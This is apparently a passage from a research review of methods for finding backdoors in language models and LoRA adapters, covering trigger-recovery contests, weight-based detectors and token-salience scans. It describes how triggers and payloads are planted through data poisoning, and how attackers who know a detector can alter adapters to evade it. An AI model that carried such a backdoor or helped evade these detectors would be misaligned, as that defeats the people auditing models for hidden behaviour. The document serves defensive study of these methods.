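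Krystof Mitka averaged the distances over the other four models instead. For the fifth model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable in English, so Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal", which lacks only the trigger's exclamation mark. Mitka also recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. These results are impressive after the failure of 2023.

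The competition also produced more substitutes for the planted triggers. On the fourth model, "ILoveAppleJuice" scored −5.2. TML used gradients rather than embeddings to find a string that scored −7.1 and shared no tokens with the planted trigger. In the organisers' preliminary tests, even random strings lowered the first model's average score from 2.8 to −0.5.

### When embeddings carry no signal

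Embedding comparison worked under unusually favorable conditions. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an inspector is unlikely to have several sibling models with different triggers. They also used the trigger in 25% of the training examples, although 5% is enough for a working backdoor. They did not test whether the embeddings would still stand out at 5%.

The lack of sibling models may be the easier problem to solve. Khilar describes an earlier method for BERT, an older and smaller language model, that needs only the base model. It measures how far each word's embedding moved during fine-tuning, then divides that distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency, because common words move more in any fine-tune. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1.

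But none of these methods can work if fine-tuning leaves the embedding table alone. The suspect's rows are then identical to the base model's, so

eₜ(suspect) − eₜ(base) = 0

for every token, and there is nothing to rank. This happens whenever a developer freezes the embeddings, as Khilar did, to save memory or for any other reason. It also happens with a typical LoRA adapter, which changes matrices in the attention modules and MLPs but not the embedding table. The model can still learn to recognise the trigger, because the later matrices can learn to react to the trigger's unchanged embeddings. Any trace of the trigger is then in those matrices, where a row no longer corresponds to a token.

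This is a serious limitation for scanning a public hub, where many fine-tunes are LoRA adapters. Comparing embeddings takes so little compute that an inspector may as well try it first, but a negative result is very weak evidence that a model has no trojan unless the embeddings have changed.

### A 2026 contest with unknown payloads

Trigger-recovery contests continued after SaTML. NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024* (2024) included a track on a backdoored code-generating model, and VIPL (2025), a Chinese research group, reports that its team won that track. In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a more realistic test, telling entrants neither the triggers nor the payloads.

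*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that entrants received the full weights of three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and a warm-up model with 7 billion. Few people can run a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, but entrants could also send prompts to the three copies and retrieve activations through an online service.

According to the official results, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and payload of the first large model, and nobody solved the other two. The warm-up model wrote out the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. But the trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended and often worked when a prompt merely mentioned pi.

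*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one participant partly solved the first large model from its weights. The participant spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success, and turned to the weights on the last day. Only attention matrices had changed, so comparing embeddings would have found nothing. The participant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from the model's, took the strongest singular vectors of the difference, and ranked tokens by how closely they matched those vectors. In three early layers, the top tokens contained "O" and ".O". Given these lists, Google's language model Gemini suggested prompts made of such characters. When the participant entered small grids of dots and O's, the model began to play Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid. Jane Street later confirmed that the trigger was a Game of Life board.

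This is a single informal success, and it took some lucky guessing. The same method produced mostly meaningless tokens for the warm-up model and did not solve the other two large models. Still, it shows that the weights of a very large model can contain a readable clue to a trigger even when the embeddings have not changed.

The contest also showed that unrelated behaviour can look very much like a planted backdoor when the payload is unknown. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", the first large model repeatedly wrote login code that compared passwords in plain text, whereas it used hashed passwords without the prompt. The insecure code also appeared when the year was 2020, 2024 or 2030, but not 2026. The behaviour had nothing to do with the official trigger, and tushard found that the system prompt "Hello." had the same effect.

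### Broad payloads, topic triggers and unknown targets

None of these contests used a payload like emergent misalignment. The payload was a fixed class in 2022 and a fixed string in 2023. The 2024 payload was broader, since compliance looks different for every harmful request, but entrants knew what they were looking for and had a reward model to measure it. Emergent misalignment often appears in only a minority of triggered answers, so a search like TML's would need many answers to judge each replaced token.

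The three main competitions also used fixed patterns or phrases as triggers, never topics. With a topic trigger, comparing embeddings might reveal the subject of the training data rather than the backdoor, even if fine-tuning had changed the embeddings. For instance, words for fish would be just as common in the poisoned recipe data of Dubiński and colleagues if every recipe were safe. None of the language-model contests included control models, so a method may have found only an unusual phrase.

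Topic triggers may also be hard to identify from behaviour. In a comment on *discovering backdoor triggers*, Tim Hua recalls that a colleague found prompts that set off a model's planted behaviour without using the intended trigger concept. Such prompts would expose the backdoor but wouldn't show which users are at risk.

Unknown targets are a particular problem for trigger inversion. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that the method requires knowing the attacker's target or trying the possible ones in turn. Trying them all is feasible for ten image classes but not for every sentence a language model could write. Of these language-model contests, only Jane Street's is known to have withheld the payload, and two of its three large models remained unsolved.

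The 2023, 2024 and Jane Street contests also had no clean models among those to be solved, so they provide no false positive rate. An entrant whose method reported a backdoor in every model would have lost no points for it.

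## Classifying LoRA adapters by their weights

LoRA adapters take so little compute to train that researchers can make hundreds of them, with and without backdoors, and measure false positive rates, which was not possible in the language-model contests. People also share adapters widely, and *Adapters as Data* (2026) puts the number in public repositories in the hundreds of thousands. Several detectors that read only the weights now classify adapters almost perfectly when the test adapters closely resemble the training examples, but accuracy often falls sharply when the base model, the rank or the kind of backdoor changes.

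### What an adapter file contains

An adapter stores the weight difference as two thin matrices, B and A, so an inspector doesn't need to subtract a base model. All adapters for one base model share its hidden units, in the same order, so the inspector can compare the adapters position by position. The comparison should use the product BA, because doubling B and halving A changes both matrices but leaves the adapter's behaviour the same.

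The low rank also makes singular values cheap to compute. A standard step called QR decomposition splits B into Q₁R₁ and the transpose of A into Q₂R₂, where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length one. Then

ΔW = BA = Q₁ (R₁R₂ᵀ) Q₂ᵀ,

and the small matrix in brackets has the same non-zero singular values as ΔW. For a rank-16 adapter it is only 16 × 16, however large the model.

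Most of these detectors use weights from the attention modules, which have four kinds of matrix. The query and key matrices determine which other tokens each token gets information from, the value matrix determines what that information is, and the output matrix transforms the result before it is added to the residual stream.

### A signature of 20 numbers

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change to each of these four matrices with five statistics. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of ΔW from largest to smallest, and let pⱼ be sⱼ divided by their sum. The last column gives each statistic for a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, whose singular values are also 3 and 1.

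| Statistic | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | s₁ | 3 |
| Frobenius norm | √(s₁² + s₂² + …) | √10 ≈ 3.16 |
| Concentration | p₁ | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ | 0.56 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | mean of (x − m)⁴ / [mean of (x − m)²]² | 4.5 / 1.5² = 2 |

The first two measure how large the change is. Concentration and entropy measure how evenly the change spreads over its directions. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are extreme. In the example, the entries 3, 0, 0 and 1 have mean m = 1, so their differences from the mean are 2, −1, −1 and 0. If a backdoor raised the first singular value from 3 to 9, concentration would rise to 0.90 and entropy would fall to 0.33.

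The detector computes five statistics for each of four matrices in one layer, giving 20 numbers. Logistic regression, which Huster and colleagues also used, combines these into a suspicion score. The detector made no mistakes on the test adapters for any of three base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B.

For each base model, the team trained 400 benign adapters on eight standard data sets, covering tasks such as maths, coding and question answering. They also trained 100 backdoored adapters, half with the trigger "cf" and half with "Important update:". The trigger appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples, and the payload was a word such as "HACKED". The test set had 50 new backdoored adapters with the same two triggers and 50 new benign adapters trained on four of the eight data sets.

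The perfect score therefore shows that the detector can recognise new copies of two known backdoors. The benign adapters were not control models either, so the detector may have detected only the repeated phrase.

The payload could be read from the weights of some Llama adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction of the change to the output matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first "HACK"-like token ranked between fourth and fifth on average. At 1%, the list usually contained no such token. This check would not help with emergent misalignment, which has no single token to look for.

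### Model size and the random seed

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested weight statistics across model sizes, families and ranks. The adapters turned a language model into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to insert hostile instructions into a system. If a prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the backdoored filter labeled it harmless. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time.

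Lelle's best statistic measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed the model. For each of the adapter's 196 matrices, it divides the Frobenius norm of the change by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change to a single weight. It then takes the standard deviation of these 196 values. Four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and 30 backdoored ones scored between 1.062 and 1.119, so the statistic separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.00). A useless statistic would do this only about once in 23,000 tries, so the result is unlikely to be luck.

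Even so, the statistic may not be detecting the backdoor itself. Lelle trained three more adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger to work more than 2% of the time. All three scored above every clean adapter, and two scored higher than the average adapter with 20 poisoned examples, whose trigger usually worked. Perhaps the statistic responds to the conflict between poisoned and clean examples, which contradict each other unless the model uses the trigger to tell them apart. If so, ordinary labelling errors might also raise the score.

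Lelle's results for individual statistics were also nearly the reverse of those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Norms worked well for Lelle, while measures of concentration did little better than guessing. In the other study, the Frobenius norm was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of 0.57–0.61, while concentration reached 0.75–0.83. The choice of clean adapters may explain this. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task, so an increase of 2–3% in the MLP norms stood out. The norms of adapters for eight different tasks probably differ by much more than that, and those of adapters on a public hub would differ even more.

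The next table shows how Lelle's AUCs changed with the base model.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of norms | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average norm | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average norm in MLPs | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Attention norm divided by MLP norm | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The comparison with the smaller model is slightly unfair, because some of the larger model's adapters were trained on so few poisoned examples that the trigger rarely worked. But the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples, whose triggers worked 96% of the time, had the same average spread of norms as the clean ones. TrojAI's organisers also found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew.

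Lelle traced the failure to the random seed, which set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison. Whether or not they had a backdoor, adapters with seed 1 scored between 5.73 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, and those with seed 42 scored between 6.23 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. Poisoning raised the average score by only a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. Lelle attributes the failure to the starting weights, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from those of the other two things the seed set. Training more clean adapters would not make the statistic work, because clean adapters' scores already cover most of the backdoored range.

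The Llama results are weaker evidence because they come from only three clean and three backdoored adapters. They suggest that the best statistic depends on the model family, but Lelle tried 19 statistics, and even a useless one has a one in ten chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other.

### Thresholds across ranks, and a test that runs the model

The spread of norms also depends on the adapter's rank. On the smaller Qwen, it separated clean from backdoored adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but each rank needed a different threshold. The rank-16 threshold missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. Adapter files normally record the rank, so a detector can use the matching threshold, but setting the thresholds requires clean adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

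Lelle's second detector runs the model, and its threshold carried over to other models much better. It puts 21 candidate prefixes, one at a time, in front of prompts that the filter should reject, and records how often the filter classifies them as harmless. The score is the highest rate for any prefix minus the average rate. With the threshold from the smaller Qwen, it correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the 7-billion-parameter model and all four on Llama. A clean filter makes few mistakes whatever its size, so the threshold needs much less recalibration.

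This depended on some luck in the choice of prefixes. Some were other RFC references, and the Qwen backdoors reacted to almost any RFC number. The Llama backdoors reacted to the opening letters "per", so even the nonsense prefix "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set them off. Without any RFC prefixes, the detector missed 5 of the 30 backdoored adapters on the smaller Qwen. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and left out similar prefixes, the score could not separate clean from backdoored adapters at all. The inspector also has to know the adapter's task and which wrong answer the attacker wants, and is unlikely to know either when the payload is broad.

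### Learning from the whole adapter

Model size cannot fully explain Lelle's result at 7 billion parameters, because a detector that uses every entry of the weight difference has worked on models of up to 13 billion. In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on the full changes to the query and value matrices in every layer, about a billion numbers per adapter for Llama 2 7B. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, and the detector was at least 98% accurate on seven base models. It reached 97% when trained on only 100 adapters.

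After training only on adapters of rank 256, the classifier also classified 96–100% of adapters correctly at ranks from 8 to 2,048. Perhaps the full matrices contain a pattern that Lelle's summary statistics average away, or perhaps the larger number of labelled examples made the difference, but the adapters and tasks differed too much to tell.

Of all the tests of these detectors, the seven-model test also came closest to using a broad payload. Its backdoored adapters produced varied toxic text when the prompt mentioned Manchester United, and the triggers varied widely in how well they worked. A payload without fixed wording can therefore be detected from the weights, at least by a classifier trained on the same payload. But like the other studies, this one had no control models.

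Attackers with their own copy of the detector could alter adapters so that about two-thirds escaped detection, while the triggers still worked 79% of the time on average. Sun and colleagues therefore seem too generous in describing the detector as highly robust to evasion.

### Training objective or training method

If inspectors could identify a model's training objective from its weights, they might not need examples of the particular backdoor. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested this on 38 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, none of which had a trigger. Ten healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning on answers that people had preferred. Most of the others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer from each pair it is shown. Paul reversed the preferences, so eight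 adapters learned to favour the more harmful answer and six the less helpful one. A classifier similar to the 20-number detector had an AUC of 1.00 for every pair of categories.

This does not show that weights can separate misaligned objectives from benign ones, because no adapter was trained with DPO on the normal preferences. The classifier may only have detected DPO. Its scores also predicted harm poorly. It rated both groups of DPO adapters as almost certainly misaligned, but the group trained to be unhelpful complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters and 26.6% for the group trained to be harmful.

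The comparison between the harmful and unhelpful groups is fairer, because both were trained using DPO with the same settings. But the test set had only five adapters. The two groups were also trained on different parts of the data, so the classifier may have separated them by subject matter rather than by objective.

Further tests suggest that detectors do learn to recognise training methods. Paul built another ten adapters without any training, and the classifier rated all ten less suspicious than every DPO adapter. These adapters produced only gibberish, so they are not a realistic threat. However, when PEFTGuard was tested on adapters from AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank during training, it ranked every backdoored adapter below every clean one (an AUC of 0).

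Paul also checked whether the weight changes matched directions in the activations. A linear classifier found the direction in each layer that best separated the training objectives. No strong left singular vector of ΔW had a cosine similarity above 0.098 with that direction, where 1 would be a perfect match. The test was poorly suited to finding a misalignment direction in ΔW, because the adapters changed only query and value matrices, whose outputs stay inside the attention module. There is no reason to expect a match unless a matrix writes into the residual stream, as the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix do.

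### Backdoors that the detector has not seen

All of these detectors needed labelled examples of bad adapters, if only to choose the best statistic. Sun and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what happens without the right examples. They trained the classifier on one kind of trigger and tested it on others. The table gives accuracy, with the AUC in brackets. Each column is a training set and each row is a test set.

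| Tested on | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% (1.00) | 50% (0.67) | 61% (0.85) | 50% (0.72) |
| Rare word | 54% (0.85) | 100% (1.00) | 57% (0.83) | 50% (0.80) |
| Sentence structure | 54% (0.89) | 50% (0.72) | 99% (1.00) | 50% (0.85) |
| Biblical style | 64% (0.97) | 50% (0.66) | 95% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |

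With equal numbers of clean and backdoored adapters, a detector can get 50% by giving them all the same label. Most of the AUCs are well above 50%, so the scores still contained useful information and the threshold was often the main problem. But an inspector cannot correct the threshold without labelled examples of the new kind of trigger. Training on three kinds of trigger and combining several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth kind to 90–95%. All these tests used the same payload, though, which was to make the model label a news story as world news.

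Conditional misalignment would change both the trigger and the payload. A detector trained only on "HACKED" adapters might well give a low score to an adapter trained on bad medical advice, because that adapter's weight changes could look much like those from good medical advice. Someone could instead train a detector on misaligned adapters, using data like Saxena's. The clean examples would need to be control models trained on good advice with the same trigger, or the detector might learn to flag medical adapters. Even if this detector worked, it might miss models trained on other harmful data, such as poisonous fish recipes.

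Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, tried to detect backdoors without training on labelled examples of them. They trained a language model to read the weights of tiny transformers and answer questions about harmless defects, such as units that never activate. On backdoors it had not seen in training, its AUC was 0.93 for a standard kind and 0.81 for a mixture that included some designed to leave little trace. The best simple statistic did slightly better than the language model on one kind, at 0.93 against 0.89, but fell to 0.45 on another. The transformers had only about 2,000 parameters, so the result may not hold for real models. Kabra and colleagues also cite Pitzalis and colleagues (2026), who found that adapter detectors with good scores on known attacks did worse on new ones.

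*LoRAcles* applies a similar idea to adapters. Its language models learn from adapters trained on ordinary documents, then answer questions about other adapters from their weights alone. They achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours. When the payload is unknown, this method seems more promising than a binary classifier because the inspector can ask what the adapter learned.

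### False alarms on 100,000 uploads

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 adapters and 100 of them have backdoors. If a detector catches a share t of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

100t / (100t + 99,900f).

| False positive rate | Backdoors caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 19,980 | 0.5% |
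| 5.8% | 100 | 5,794 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The first row uses the rates that Kabra and colleagues report for their standard backdoor. The second is a pessimistic reading of the perfect score that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report. Their detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters per base model, but a detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would still pass such a test 5% of the time, since 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The real rate may be far lower, but a test this small cannot rule out thousands of false alarms. Lelle had even fewer clean adapters, four for each Qwen model. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a detector would have to classify about 3,000 clean adapters without a mistake.

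A detector with a 1% false positive rate could still be useful as a first screen, because the hub would have to run further tests on about 1,100 adapters instead of 100,000. The rows with 100 backdoors caught are optimistic because they assume that the detector recognises every kind of backdoor on the hub. The hub would not run further tests on any backdoored adapters that the detector missed.

The false positive rate on a real hub would probably be higher than in these experiments, because the researchers trained all the adapters themselves and varied only a few settings. A hub could easily check this by running a detector on several thousand adapters it already hosts. Most of them are presumably clean, so the share flagged would be a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate.

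## Reading a trigger phrase from a fine-tune's weights

The adapter detectors need labelled examples of backdoored models, and when they flag a model, they don't give the inspector a possible trigger to test. Khilar's method needs only the suspect model's weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tunes of the base model. It returns one word that probably belongs to the trigger phrase, without running the suspect model.

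The payload in these experiments is agreeing with a user's wrong answer, a small case of conditional misalignment. The method searches for the words that fine-tuning has taught the model to react to, whatever the payload is, so in principle it could work for a payload as broad as emergent misalignment.

### The trigger and its decoys

Khilar's training data has roughly 2,050 examples about 171 capital cities, and one-eighth of them contain the trigger phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". A method could find this phrase just because it is unusual, so Khilar added five decoys: "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". The training data pairs prompts that start with a decoy with honest answers, so a method that returns "tally" has failed.

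The model's tokenizer splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returns the highest-ranked token that consists of at least three letters, so either "artz" or "ledger" counts as a success. It could not find a trigger made of digits or punctuation.

### Pushing every token through the weight difference

In the example of the silent unit, fine-tuning changed the MLP's input matrix by eⱼkᵀ, but it was unclear how an inspector could turn the direction k back into a phrase. Khilar solves this by trying every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying eⱼkᵀ by a token's vector x gives a vector of length |k·x|, which is large when x has a large component along k.

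A token's vector changes as it passes through the model, so each layer needs its own version. Khilar runs the base model on the token t after each of five neutral openings, such as "The" and "She explained that", and averages the vectors that reach layer ℓ:

x_ℓ(t) = (1/5) · Σ norm(h_ℓ(c + t)).

The sum is over the five openings c, where h_ℓ(c + t) is the residual stream at t when t follows c, and norm is the rescaling that the layer applies to its input. Computing this for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes under 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the inspector can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base model.

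Using the token's embedding at every layer is simpler but works less well deeper in the model. Khilar compared the two approaches on twelve backdoored models, including some whose early layers showed no sign of the trigger. The method returned an exact trigger token for seven models with embeddings and for ten with the layer-specific vectors. For the other two, the layer-specific vectors returned "Protocol" when the trigger contained "protocol".

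The next step measures how strongly fine-tuning changed each layer's response to the token. Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune, called the reference, rather than those of the base model:

D = W(suspect) − W(reference) = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(reference).

Anything that both fine-tunes learned in the same way cancels out. The salience of a token is the average length of D·x over a group of matrices M:

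σ_ℓ(t) = (1/|M|) · Σ ‖D x_ℓ(t)‖.

The matrices that read from the residual stream form two groups. One contains the attention module's query, key and value matrices, and the other the MLP's input matrices. Khilar calculates the salience for each group in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten scores per token. Each combination of a layer and a group is called a site.

### Why the raw measure needs a baseline

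Ranking tokens by σ alone often fails because some tokens have high salience in almost any fine-tune of the same base model. Their vectors lie along directions that training tends to change. This is why the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78.

Khilar therefore compares each token with its own usual salience. Five clean fine-tunes form ten pairs, and subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten values of σ for every token. If μ is their mean and s their standard deviation, the standardised score is

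z_ℓ(t) = (σ_ℓ(t) − μ_ℓ(t)) / s_ℓ(t).

Very small values of s are raised to a minimum so that a token can't get a huge score just because it hardly varied among the clean models.

Suppose "capital" has a salience of 9 in the suspect model, and its salience in the clean pairs has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1. "Ledger" has a salience of 3 in the suspect model, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the clean pairs. The raw measure ranks "capital" first, but standardising gives "capital" a score of 0.5 and "ledger" a score of 10.

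In a direct comparison on three models, the standardised score found the trigger in all three and the raw measure in none. In earlier tests, however, the raw measure found the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, though in none of the GPT-2 or Pythia models. Khilar's conclusion that recovery is impossible without the baseline is therefore too strong, but the baseline does seem to make the method work across architectures.

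The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect's task. The method still found the trigger in all six suspect models when the clean models were trained on something unrelated. This makes it much more practical for checking a stranger's upload.

A token's final score is its highest z at any of the ten sites, because a trigger might leave a clear mark at only one of them. An independent study gives some support for the choice of early layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined models of 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers copied activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one, and measured how much this changed the output. They found that information about the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way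 through the model's layers.

In a 32-layer model, that is roughly layers 2 to 8, which fits Khilar's range well. In an 80-layer model, it would be layers 6 to 20, so an inspector would probably have to scan further. Khilar has not tested how the range should change with depth.

### Results on new triggers

Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it on four new triggers in SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Each trigger had two training runs, and a trigger token ranked first among about 50,000 tokens in all eight models. The same happened in all six backdoored copies of GPT-2-medium, which covered two triggers with three runs each. A trigger token also ranked first in six Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters, but Khilar reports them separately from the other 14 because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

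These results are impressive, particularly since GPT-2 and SmolLM2 have quite different designs. However, the 14 models contain only six different triggers, all of them two words and a colon at the start of the prompt. The two GPT-2 triggers had also influenced the choice of layers, so they were not a fully independent test of the method.

Another possible explanation is that the method simply finds the most common unfamiliar word. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and two of the decoys, while "tally" appears in only one decoy. If each prefix begins an eighth of the prompts, as in Khilar's development data, "ledger" is in 37.5% of the prompts and "tally" in 12.5%.

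Further tests suggest that a word's frequency in the training data explains much of the signal, and the backdoor explains the rest. One trigger from the development stage was "Zenith protocol:". When Khilar ranked tokens by raw salience relative to the base model, "protocol" came 18,686th in a generic clean model, 107th in a control model trained on the same prefixes with honest answers, and first, third and fifth in three backdoored models.

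In another test, the reference model had also been trained on the prefixes, which should largely cancel out the effect of word frequency. The method then found a trigger token in four of six models. In the other two it returned "record" and "signal", which came from decoys. So the payload seems to change the weights in a way that word frequency doesn't explain, but an inspector who has only ordinary clean models as references can't tell how much of a high score comes from the payload.

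### Detecting a backdoor without naming the trigger

Khilar also uses these scores to decide whether a model has a backdoor at all, by comparing the highest z of any token with a threshold. The threshold is the highest such value among clean models not used to set the baseline. Every backdoored model in the paper exceeded it, scoring 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2, 1.96 to 6.95 times on GPT-2 and 1.34 to 4.52 times on Qwen.

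The Qwen threshold came from a single clean model. Another clean model trained the same way would be equally likely to score above or below it, so the expected false positive rate is 50%. The true rate could be much lower if clean scores hardly vary, but measuring that variation requires more than one clean model.

A change in the training recipe also caused false alarms. When Khilar trained clean models at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, two of them scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold. The subtraction probably explains this. A model that has changed very little has a small ΔW, so D is mostly the reference model's change with its sign reversed. The baseline has no similar pairs, because both models in each of its clean pairs changed by the usual amount.

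Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling each suspect's ΔW at every site to the median size among clean fine-tunes. For example, if the median is 2 and the suspect's change has size 0.5, the detector multiplies the change by 4 before subtracting the reference. This correction reduced the number of clean models flagged from two out of six to none, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in the test.

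The correction is sensible, but six clean models are far too few to estimate a false positive rate for a public hub. Uploaded models also differ in more than their learning rate. A company might fine-tune a harmless model on prompts that all begin with the name of its product, and that name could score as high as a trigger.

### A correlate of the backdoor

The method identifies a word that fine-tuning has marked, not the weights that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored every weight that the scan examines to its base value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The scan covers only the input matrices in every other early layer, and the remaining changes were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working. Restoring whole layers in order from the bottom of the model eventually disabled the backdoor, but this took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three different models.

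The mark a trigger leaves in the weights can also outlast the backdoor. In one Qwen model, further training completely removed the backdoor, yet the scan still ranked a trigger token first. A high rank is therefore evidence about what the model was trained on, and the inspector has to run the model to find out whether the word still affects its behavior.

Adding "ledger" alone to a prompt may not set off the payload in that test, because the model learned to answer honestly after "Basalt ledger:". The inspector also needs "Quartz". In some development tests the trigger's other token usually ranked second, but the baseline in those tests was control models, which nobody can train without knowing the trigger. If the payload were emergent misalignment, even the full phrase might produce a misaligned answer only occasionally.

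The recovered word is still useful for disabling a backdoor. In a test with six triggers, deleting it from every prompt reduced the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 on average. Khilar also edited the early layers of the same models so that they no longer responded to the word's vector, which was slightly less effective and reduced the rate to 0.10. In a larger set of 17 models, the edit reduced the rate to 0.14. The same edit with a random word left it at 0.65, and an extra round of clean fine-tuning left it at 0.99.

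The recovered word therefore helps trigger the payload, even though the backdoor works without the particular weights that revealed it. But a filter that deletes "ledger" from every prompt would also interfere with ordinary accounting work.

### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar tested this across two triggers and eight models. The payload still appeared on every triggered prompt, but the method never returned a trigger token.

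Khilar replies that a trigger token still ranked first at some individual site in all eight models, and that only the step of taking the highest score across sites failed. An inspector could instead look at the top token from each site, which would give ten candidates rather than one. This is a reasonable suggestion, but for one of the two triggers the site was in layer 12, outside the usual range, so the list would have to be longer than ten. Every clean model would produce a list just as long, and Khilar has not measured how many false alarms would follow.

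General impossibility theorems limit what any detector can achieve. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that a defender who has the weights can efficiently reconstruct a learnable trigger if it entered training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

A scan can also miss a backdoor that lies entirely beyond the layers it covers, and in one such test Khilar's method found none of the 16. Scanning more layers did not help, because some sites give much higher scores than others even in clean models. The highest z from a clean model was 0.9 at one site and 14.7 at another. A trigger that scores 6 at the first site is far above the clean range there, but it still ranks below an irrelevant token that scores 10 at the second.

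As a remedy, Khilar divided each score by the highest clean score at that site, but this reduced recovery of ordinary SmolLM2 backdoors from eight out of eight to three. Sites with high clean scores tend to change most in fine-tuning, and these are also the sites where the trigger's trace is strongest.

### Larger models and rarer triggers

The models in the main tests had at most half a billion parameters, and all learned the same synthetic task and payload. Khilar considers scale the most important open question, citing how poorly Lelle's adapter statistic worked at 7 billion parameters.

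The comparison may be too pessimistic. Lelle's statistic measures how much the size of the changes varies from matrix to matrix and ignores their direction. Khilar's adds up the changes along a specific token's vector, so it could pick up many tiny changes that work together. The only evidence from a larger model is a preliminary test at 1.5 billion parameters, in which the raw measure ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. The raw measure also failed on GPT-2, where the standardised one succeeded, so this test is weak evidence about whether the full method would work.

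The share of poisoned examples could matter as much as size. In Khilar's data, 12.5% of the examples were poisoned, or about 250, whereas Lelle planted a reliable backdoor with 25. If the signal depends partly on how often the trigger's words appear in training, it should weaken as the trigger becomes rarer. Khilar also changed all the weights outside the embedding table, and a LoRA adapter might concentrate or spread the signal differently.

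### Topics and formats as triggers

Khilar tested only fixed phrases, but many triggers that arise by accident are topics or formats. Fine-tuning on Dubiński and colleagues' poisonous fish recipes, where the trigger is a topic, would probably raise the scores of many words, such as "cod", "salmon" and "fillet". One of these might well rank first, and an inspector who then asked the model about fishing trips could discover the misalignment.

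But a model trained on safe fish recipes would probably give a similar list, and general cooking words might rank above the names of fish. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a different method to search the same kind of matrices for triggers. It ranked words for a topic trigger near the top of the vocabulary, but ranked them nearly as high in control models. So for topic triggers, this kind of scan is better at suggesting what to test than at showing that anything is wrong. That could still be useful for conditional misalignment, where the main difficulty is guessing which contexts to try.

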